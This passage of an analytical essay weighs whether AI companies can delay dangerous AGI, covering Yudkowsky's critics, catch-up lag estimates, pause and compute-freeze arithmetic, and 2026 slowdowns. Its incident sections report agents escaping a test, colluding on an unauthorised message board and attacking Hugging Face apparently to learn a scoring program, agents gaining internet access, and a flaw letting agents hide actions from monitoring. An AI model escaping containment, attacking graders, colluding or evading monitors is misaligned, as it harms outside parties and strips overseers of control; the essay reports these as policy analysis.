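The reader thought Hubinger was too dismissive, which seems right, because a deadline constrains anyone trying to solve alignment, whatever their method. But Hubinger's remark does apply to the debate about buying time. Larsen and his co-authors never expected the leading companies to abstain forever, so Yudkowsky needs premise 4, that alignment will take longer than the time available, to show that their plan fails. Yudkowsky's reply to Hubinger in the same discussion was about other difficulties that Hubinger wanted on the list, which Yudkowsky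 thought less central than his own.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part in the 2021 chat, denied premise 4 more directly. He proposed running only systems mathematically proven to behave within safe limits, and eventually having powerful AI hardware check such a proof before it runs any software. If every chip worked this way, a careless developer could not run a dangerous system either, so the proposal would also undermine premise 3. Yudkowsky answered that modern AI consists of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody understands. People can prove that the arithmetic is accurate to within some margin, but he did not see how that could lead to a proof about what a mind is trying to do in the outside world. Omohundro thought this was within reach, but conceded that getting society to accept and install the system was a separate problem.

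Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the most detailed response to Eliezer Yudkowsky that year, accepted much of his political pessimism. Christiano agreed that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, requiring a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases. In 2019 he had been undecided about whether humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence further.

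Christiano mainly disagrees with premise 3, because he doubts that a single unaligned AGI would be fatal whenever it arrived. He expects slightly weaker systems to have changed the world by the time someone builds an AI that could overpower humanity with nanotechnology. If those systems are aligned, they can advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. For example, they might have found and repaired the software flaws that a later unaligned AI would exploit. Each of these steps lowers the risk without having to be a pivotal act.

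Christiano also thought the pivotal act was a bad plan. A company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He expected governments to respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky imagined. An ordinary policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still thought it more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was. Yudkowsky had already dismissed governments in the chat, so their disagreement here is about politics. Christiano admitted that someone who knew far more about government might be able to justify Yudkowsky's confidence.

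Christiano also challenges premise 4. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures, and that AI will help with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He gives little weight to MIRI's failure to solve the problem, since he thinks MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. This undermines Yudkowsky's confidence that the lead will be too short, but doesn't show that it will be long enough.

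Even if Christiano is right, the leading companies would still need alignment, because the helpful systems he describes must be aligned before they can help, and somebody has to build them. A careful company that stopped too early might therefore leave the world with fewer defences when a careless developer arrived. He does reject the idea that one company must align an overwhelmingly powerful system all at once.

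*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects anonymous comments on Yudkowsky's list from eight members of the team, who did not speak for the company. Four comments address point 4, the claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Three are marked "unclear" and one "mostly disagree". One respondent thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western AI companies seemed feasible and could buy time or even end the period in which an unaligned AGI might destroy the world. Others pointed out that extreme circumstances can produce extreme political changes, or that the culture around AI could shift.

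The team disagreed with Yudkowsky most strongly about the pivotal act. They agreed that something has to end the dangerous period, but most did not think this required a sudden, unilateral action by a few people. One respondent listed uses of AGI that seemed better, such as explaining the risks of misalignment and designing better regulation. Yudkowsky thinks a tiny group has to save the world from everyone else, but this respondent expected a tiny group to want a dangerously ambitious AGI and the vast majority of people to oppose it. Some of the team also thought that people could end the dangerous period with limited AI systems, or with no AI at all. They reject premise 3, because they think cooperation could stop the careless developer. They also reject the assumption behind premise 4 that only a very powerful aligned AGI could do so.

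The survey is limited because it covered only eight people at one company, and they had a professional interest in believing that companies like theirs could cooperate safely. The respondents also noted that they often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied about the risk, a difference that a single rating could not show. Still, they worked at the company that Yudkowsky expected to reach AGI first, and several of them thought cooperation was a realistic option. They suggested work on controlling access to compute and on norms about what to publish.

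Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. But he thought the existing arguments made this plausible enough to justify a great deal of work. If he is right, a careless developer could run an AGI at full power without causing a catastrophe, so premise 3 is a serious possibility but not a certainty.

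The DeepMind respondent who favoured cooperation between Western companies thought it especially promising if AGI was close. In that case, only a few companies might be able to build it, so an agreement between them could cover nearly every relevant developer. But the agreement would have to achieve something permanent before anyone outside it caught up.

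## How fast do others catch up, and how long a delay does that allow?

In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that a second developer would be able to build AGI three months to two years after the first. Researchers have since measured how quickly existing capabilities get cheaper and how far followers trail the leaders. None of these measurements is about AGI itself, but they give a better basis than guesswork for estimating how long the leading companies could delay it. The possible delay ranges from a few weeks to several years, depending on who holds back and what they stop doing.

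### Cheaper training has two effects

The cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

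In slightly simplified notation, they write the relationship between money and performance as

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

A developer invests *i* dollars. *H* converts the dollars into a number of computing operations, and it improves as chips get cheaper. *A* converts the operations into performance, *p*, and it improves as researchers find better algorithms.

The money needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. The performance that a given budget can achieve also rises every year, which they call the performance effect. It allows the richest developers to reach capabilities that nobody had before. As training gets cheaper, a large investor can train a model with some new capability first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the investor has much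 stronger models, so it has kept its advantage even though all three now have the original capability.

A company selling a chatbot cares mostly about its advantage over rivals. For existential risk, a model's absolute capability matters more, because an unaligned AGI remains dangerous even if someone else has a better one. Pilz and colleagues share Yudkowsky's worry that restraint by the leading developers would not stop others from eventually building an uncontrollable model. They think a joint pause would probably work only while few developers can reach the dangerous capability, and that a long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

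The leader's advantage offers some protection if its models are used defensively, for instance to repair software flaws, as Christiano suggested. This won't work everywhere, since even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one. It also won't work if the strongest models are hard to control. And a long pause by the leaders would shrink the advantage this defence depends on.

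The discussion so far assumes fixed budgets, but the leaders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3. A developer that could just afford to train GPT-3 in 2020 and never raised its budget was further from the frontier three years later, even though GPT-3 had become cheap to train. The price of using models shows a similar pattern. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given score on benchmarks, which are standard tests, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from using more expensive models.

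Rising costs keep the newest capabilities out of followers' reach only while the leaders keep spending. If the leaders pause, followers just have to match capabilities that already exist, and the cost of doing that keeps falling.

### How fast do the costs fall?

Epoch AI measured hardware progress by dividing the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which uses older data, estimates that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning, or grew by a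 factor of 1.4 a year. The calculations below use 1.4, which is near the bottom of the newer range. Both figures rely on the manufacturers' specifications, but the performance a developer actually gets per dollar depends on the software, the type of model and how well the chips work together.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from how much compute different models used and how well they performed. The usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. Their data stop in 2023, before post-training became the main source of gains. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, nearly all the evidence suggests that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But some estimates depend on doubtful statistical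 assumptions, and relaxing those assumptions could change the estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch's central figure is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the gain may come from better training data, not better algorithms.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training. This could be too high, because later developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the tests, and newer models often improve their scores by using more compute to answer, which isn't counted as training compute. In an exchange about these results, Shah nonetheless agreed that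 threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

A follower knows that what it is attempting is possible and often roughly how others did it, whereas a developer at the frontier who wants to go further with the same compute has nobody to copy. The catch-up rate for followers could therefore be 16 while the rate for the leader is 3, and the calculations below need both.

### How far behind are the followers?

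Epoch AI measured the lag between real models without needing to know what anyone spent. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best model in the world was not clearly better than it. The lag averaged four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

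"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153, released in November 2025). By the stricter standard, K2.6 was at least five months behind.

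The measured lag is also shorter on tests that developers can see in advance. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing it. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models prepare for the public tests. Badly configured hosting services may also have lowered Chinese models' scores on the private tests, since testers often ran these models through outside services to keep the questions secret.

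On these data the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that the lag is shrinking. They divide recent history into eras, each beginning when a leading company makes a new kind of advance, and measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of the era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Three eras are few to draw a trend from, and the choice of starting model affects the result. For example, an open-weight model took six months to match GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues also say they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although the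 open-weight Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined benchmarks.

Tests of cyberattack skills are more relevant to danger than most of these other tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that AISI used specific hacking tasks and simulated networks, and that it warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

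Kimi K3 shows that benchmark comparisons can mislead about how far behind a competitor is. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). K3 beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

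Most of these results fall between four and ten months. The real lead could be longer, because the measurements compare released models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and leading companies sometimes never release their best models. But followers also take time to release their models, so adding the full 218 days would overstate the lead.

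### Copying and theft

The followers have stayed this close with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference, and finds the best evidence for distillation from the leaders' models. On a broad range of tasks, distillation may reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

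Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen model scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Distillation doesn't need an enormous amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) can be enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But companies that distil a model still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

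Followers can also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Still, MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't get everything they need by copying. An Epoch AI writer says that the leaders copy the followers too, and doubts that a company with a tenth of the compute can fully keep up.

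The leading companies can partly control their lead by withholding releases and keeping methods secret, but neither slows the fall in hardware prices.

Theft is different because a thief doesn't need a training budget. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the parameters of the most capable models. A worried company can avoid this risk by cancelling the training run, but if it trains a dangerous model and locks it away, somebody could still steal the file.

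### A follower with a hundredth of the budget

Suppose the leader can just afford to train a dangerous system, and another developer has 1/100 of the leader's budget. Each year a dollar buys *h* times as much compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of *a*. The cost of the system therefore falls by a factor of *h* × *a* a year, and the second developer can afford it after

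*t* = ln(100) / ln(*h* × *a*) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *h* = 1.4 and *a* = 3, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and the wait is 3.2 years. With *a* = 6 it is 2.2 years. Epoch's newer hardware figure of 1.49 shortens these only slightly, to 3.1 and 2.1 years. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, as the table shows for *h* = 1.4.

| Follower's budget, as a share of the leader's | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 16 | *a* = 60 |
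|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 1/100 | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

At *a* = 3, the budget needed to build the system falls tenfold every 1.6 years. If the leader's run would cost $1 billion, a developer with $1 million could afford the same capability in less than five years. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that the number of actors able to build AGI will keep growing. The wait starts when the leader could first afford the system, so it is the same whether or not the leader builds it.

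The measured lags are much shorter than those in the first row for *a* = 3 or 6, mainly because the formula holds the follower's budget constant. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, a factor of four a year, and some estimates are slightly higher. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both increase their compute 4.5-fold a year, 4.5 replaces *h* in the formula, and the lag is 10.6 months at *a* = 3 and 8.4 months at *a* = 6. These lags are very close to the eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks. The match may be partly luck, since the tenfold gap is approximate, but it suggests that growing budgets explain much of the difference.

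The formula also leaves out copying, theft and open weights, all of which shorten the wait. Theft or an open-weight release can reduce it to almost nothing. But the formula includes only the cost of the final training run. A developer with $1 million would also have to pay for experiments, find good data and hire people who can make a large training run work. Developers with small budgets would probably have to wait longer than the table suggests unless someone else does most of this work.

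### A pause that others don't join

Suppose the leaders stop just before they can build a dangerous system, and the nearest developer outside the pause is four months behind. A three-month pause delays the system by three months, but a twelve-month pause delays it by only four, because the outsider builds it then. A pause of length *P* therefore delays the first dangerous system by at most the smaller of *P* and *L*, where *L* is the lead over the nearest non-participant. Once the lead is gone, a second pause adds no delay.

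*L* depends on which companies pause. Starting with Opus 4.5, Anthropic and OpenAI between them released a new model every 51 days on average, so if either paused alone, the other could plausibly overtake it within weeks. If all the leading American companies paused together, the nearest outsiders would probably be Chinese companies, and *L* might be four to ten months. If the Chinese companies joined too, the nearest outsiders would have far smaller budgets, and *L* might be a year or more. Persuading one more company to pause therefore adds very little delay unless it is the last one at its level, in which case it could add a lot.

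The limit of *L* assumes that the outsider keeps working at its usual speed, but it may slow down if it depends on the leaders' work. Suppose the leaders pause for 12 months when they are 12 months of work from a dangerous system and the outsider is 16 months away. The outsider takes four months to reach the point where the leaders paused, partly by copying models they have already released. If its speed then halves because it has nobody left to copy, the remaining 12 months of work take 24, and it would reach the dangerous system 28 months after the pause began. The leaders get there after 24 months. The pause therefore delays the dangerous system by the full 12 months, even though the lead was only four.

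Some evidence supports this kind of dependence. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and for the next year and a half OpenAI mostly made it cheaper and faster rather than much more capable, while open-weight models kept improving. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined measure for that period, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The followers caught up but did not pass the frontier while it was advancing slowly, and the next big advance, reasoning models, came from OpenAI. This isn't a clean test, because OpenAI and others were working on reasoning all along. It is also weak evidence about a follower that has become nearly as rich as the leaders.

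Outsiders' dependence on the leaders slows them less when a pause comes at the last moment. If the leaders have already released a model that is almost dangerous, outsiders can learn from it until their own models are almost as capable. This counts against the late pause that Larsen and his co-authors valued most. A leader that wants to pause late would do better to keep its last few models before the pause private.

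The calculation leaves out the possibility that the outsider also holds back, which it might do if it is frightened by the same evidence or by whatever made the leaders stop. It also assumes that the leaders resume exactly where they left off, which is wrong if the overhang objection is correct.

### Freezing compute for everyone

Restraint could buy much more time if it covered every developer and limited compute instead of stopping all work. Imagine a system that is due in five years on current trends. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve by a factor of *a*, so effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows by 4.5 × *a* a year. Now freeze the size of the largest training runs. Only algorithms continue to improve, and the system arrives after

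*T* = 5 × ln(4.5 × *a*) / ln(*a*) years.

This is 11.8 years at *a* = 3, a delay of almost seven years, and 9.2 years at *a* = 6, a delay of a little over four. A freeze achieves less when algorithms improve faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes for its simulations that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software, which here includes data. If that is right, a freeze doubles the wait to ten years.

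These results assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful. At *a* = 3, better algorithms alone would have to reduce the compute needed about 450,000-fold over those 11.8 years, and the easiest improvements would probably run out long before that. Algorithmic research also needs compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a technique called multi-query attention saves almost no training compute, while the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Some improvements help only in large runs, so researchers confined to today's scale would miss part of their benefit. If the freeze reduced *a* from 3 to 2, the system would take nearly 19 years.

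Automated research could have the opposite effect. Forethought considers a case in which AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Nobody knows how much that would raise *a*, especially with frozen compute. But if it raised *a* to 10 from the start, the system would arrive after 5.7 years with the freeze and 3.4 without it, so the freeze would delay the system by only a little over two years. A freeze on the size of training runs would not by itself prevent automated research, because companies could still use their existing chips to run AI researchers.

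The MIRI post's rate of 16 to 60 measures how quickly followers repeat what others have done. It does not belong in this formula, because during a freeze someone has to reach the dangerous capability for the first time. Once someone has, that higher rate would apply to everyone behind them.

The calculation also assumes that nobody cheats. A freeze that covers only the leading companies is the same as any other pause that others don't join. How governments might enforce a wider freeze is a separate problem.

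### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

Companies may keep buying chips during a pause in training. Hardware would then pile up while nobody trains larger models, and progress might jump when the pause ends. A pause could therefore gain much less time than its length suggests. This is known as the compute overhang objection.

At *a* = 3, a leading company's effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold in a year. Suppose the company stops large training runs for twelve months but keeps receiving chips and improving its algorithms. Its first training run after the pause can use the whole 13.5-fold increase at once. If that run takes three months, the company will have the resulting model fifteen months after the pause began instead of twelve, so the year-long pause delays the model by three months.

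The jump could also be dangerous in itself. Without a pause, the company would probably have trained one or two models of intermediate strength. These might have shown the first signs of deception in a still correctable form, and they would have given alignment researchers something closer to the dangerous system to study. After a pause with a full overhang, the next model is much stronger than any model anyone has tested.

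One reply is that even in the worst case, the pause doesn't make the dangerous system arrive any earlier, and it gives alignment researchers an extra year to think about weaker models. Any harm must therefore come from the size of the jump after the pause. That would be a real harm, but it depends on companies taking the whole jump in a single step. They could instead agree that each training run after the pause will use at most three times the effective compute of the one before, and test each model before starting the next. A 13.5-fold increase would then take three runs. At three months each, the runs would take nine months, which would preserve most of the year's delay.

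The overhang may also be smaller than 13.5-fold. A company that expects a long pause has less reason to buy expensive chips and may find it harder to raise the money for them. Most of AI companies' compute goes on experiments, so a pause that covers large experiments would also slow the improvement in algorithms. If a company stopped buying chips and improving its algorithms altogether, the same money would still buy 1.4 or 1.5 times as much compute a year later, a much smaller jump. Pilz and colleagues also point out that larger training runs are a serious engineering challenge because more chips have to work together efficiently. A company that hadn't done a large run for a year might not be able to use all its new hardware straight away.

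These replies work best for a long pause that companies expect and that covers more than the final training runs. They are weaker for a pause of a few months after an alarming test, because companies would already have ordered the chips, investors would expect training to resume, and researchers would keep working on algorithms. Most of the overhang would probably still appear after such a short pause.

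A gradual restart also takes time, which the companies have only if nobody outside the agreement is about to overtake them. If they have a four-month lead and pause for twelve months, an outsider will have built the dangerous system before they can decide how quickly to resume.

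## How much have companies actually slowed down?

In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies began to talk openly about slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for days or weeks, which was far less than the slowdowns being discussed. By early December, the longest delay to a training run that either had announced was about six weeks, and capabilities seemed to be rising at least as fast as before.

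### What people at the companies said

In July 2026, employees of several leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 people have signed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

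The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that somebody could slow it later if necessary. They did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing such tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive.

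"Pacing" is a weaker word than "pausing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post about the statement, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On this interpretation, a company could keep its word while its models improved faster than ever.

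Amodei (2026) asked for more than this on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who could check whether a company was slowing down but would not slow it themselves. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

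*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Dario Amodei's rivals endorsed his essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which proposed no measures, so their support for slower development was a real change. But in the endorsements Berkowitz quotes, none of the three rivals named a training run or release that his company would postpone. Altman did say in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

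That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know they only wanted regulation that suited them. This was a fair test, though his motives may have been hostile.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line with little supervision. The agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

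METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal, but he was worried because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and urged every leading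 company to act as if this incident had been its own.

The incident helps explain why the companies stopped training and testing rather than only holding back products. A model trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that involve computers can attack outsiders long before its release if there are gaps in the barriers around those tasks.

### What stopped, and for how long

The table lists the main stoppages from August onwards. OpenAI described its August stoppages in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) also covered Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

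| Date (2026) | Company | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Existing products | Two weeks | Safety measures after the Hugging Face attack |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Existing products | At least ten days | Safety measures after the Hugging Face attack |
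| August | Anthropic | External tests of hacking skills, and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Other training | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Tests of its own security | 11 days | A model in training gained internet access |
| October | OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Indefinite, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
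| November to January | Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next model | Releases of finished models | At least six weeks | Better alignment and security |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some new models, and full internal use of one | Limited internal use of that model | Not stated | Inadequate filters against misuse, unfinished tests and controls |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. An agent in a training run had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

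OpenAI used the pause to look for weaknesses in its security. It had teams of agents try to escape its restricted research environments, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents also found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many popular web programs use. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

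METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

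The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra probably delayed OpenAI's customers less than it first appeared. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November, when it appeared in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. Customers therefore waited at most about eight weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

A longer delay came earlier in the year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in a newsletter critical of Anthropic, quotes an October post in which Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. Four months is a long time to withhold a commercial product, but Anthropic could still use the model for its own research.

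### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay to Anthropic's pre-training run is closest to what Larsen and his co-authors hoped for in 2022. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the relevant paragraph in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong.

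Some reports confused this with the delayed releases. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until it improved its misuse filters, but he didn't say how long that pause would last. The six weeks apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. This is a stronger form of restraint than withholding a finished product, because even Anthropic's own researchers can't use the model.

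Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Olson had counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four leading companies combined, so another 100 would be a large increase. However, many of the transferred staff may work on ordinary computer security, which Olson's count may not include. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

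Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, but it is short, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

It is hard to tell how much any of this slowed Anthropic down. Archimedes, a LessWrong commenter, asked whether the company had just finished pre-training one set of models and was spending its compute on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the run starts.

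Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. On 26 October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic filed a prospectus saying that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. Outside evaluators could check the details. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

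Even a real six-week delay may postpone the finished model by less than six weeks. At the growth rate of 13.5-fold a year used earlier, effective compute increases by about 35% in six weeks. If Anthropic keeps adding chips and improving its algorithms, the January run can be that much larger than the November one would have been, or reach the same capability in less training time. Amodei also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

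Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks does matter for competition, since a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. But it would delay AGI only slightly, and if OpenAI or Google reaches AGI first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone it at all.

### Was existential risk the reason?

One way to judge whether existential risk motivated a company's decision is to ask whether a company that cared only about customers, lawsuits and its reputation would have done the same. Such a company would probably have paused as OpenAI did in August and September. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, since few customers want to give their passwords to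 an agent that exceeds its authority. Anthropic's misuse filters are mainly meant to stop people from using its models for things like cyberattacks, which would worry a company even if it had no concerns about AGI.

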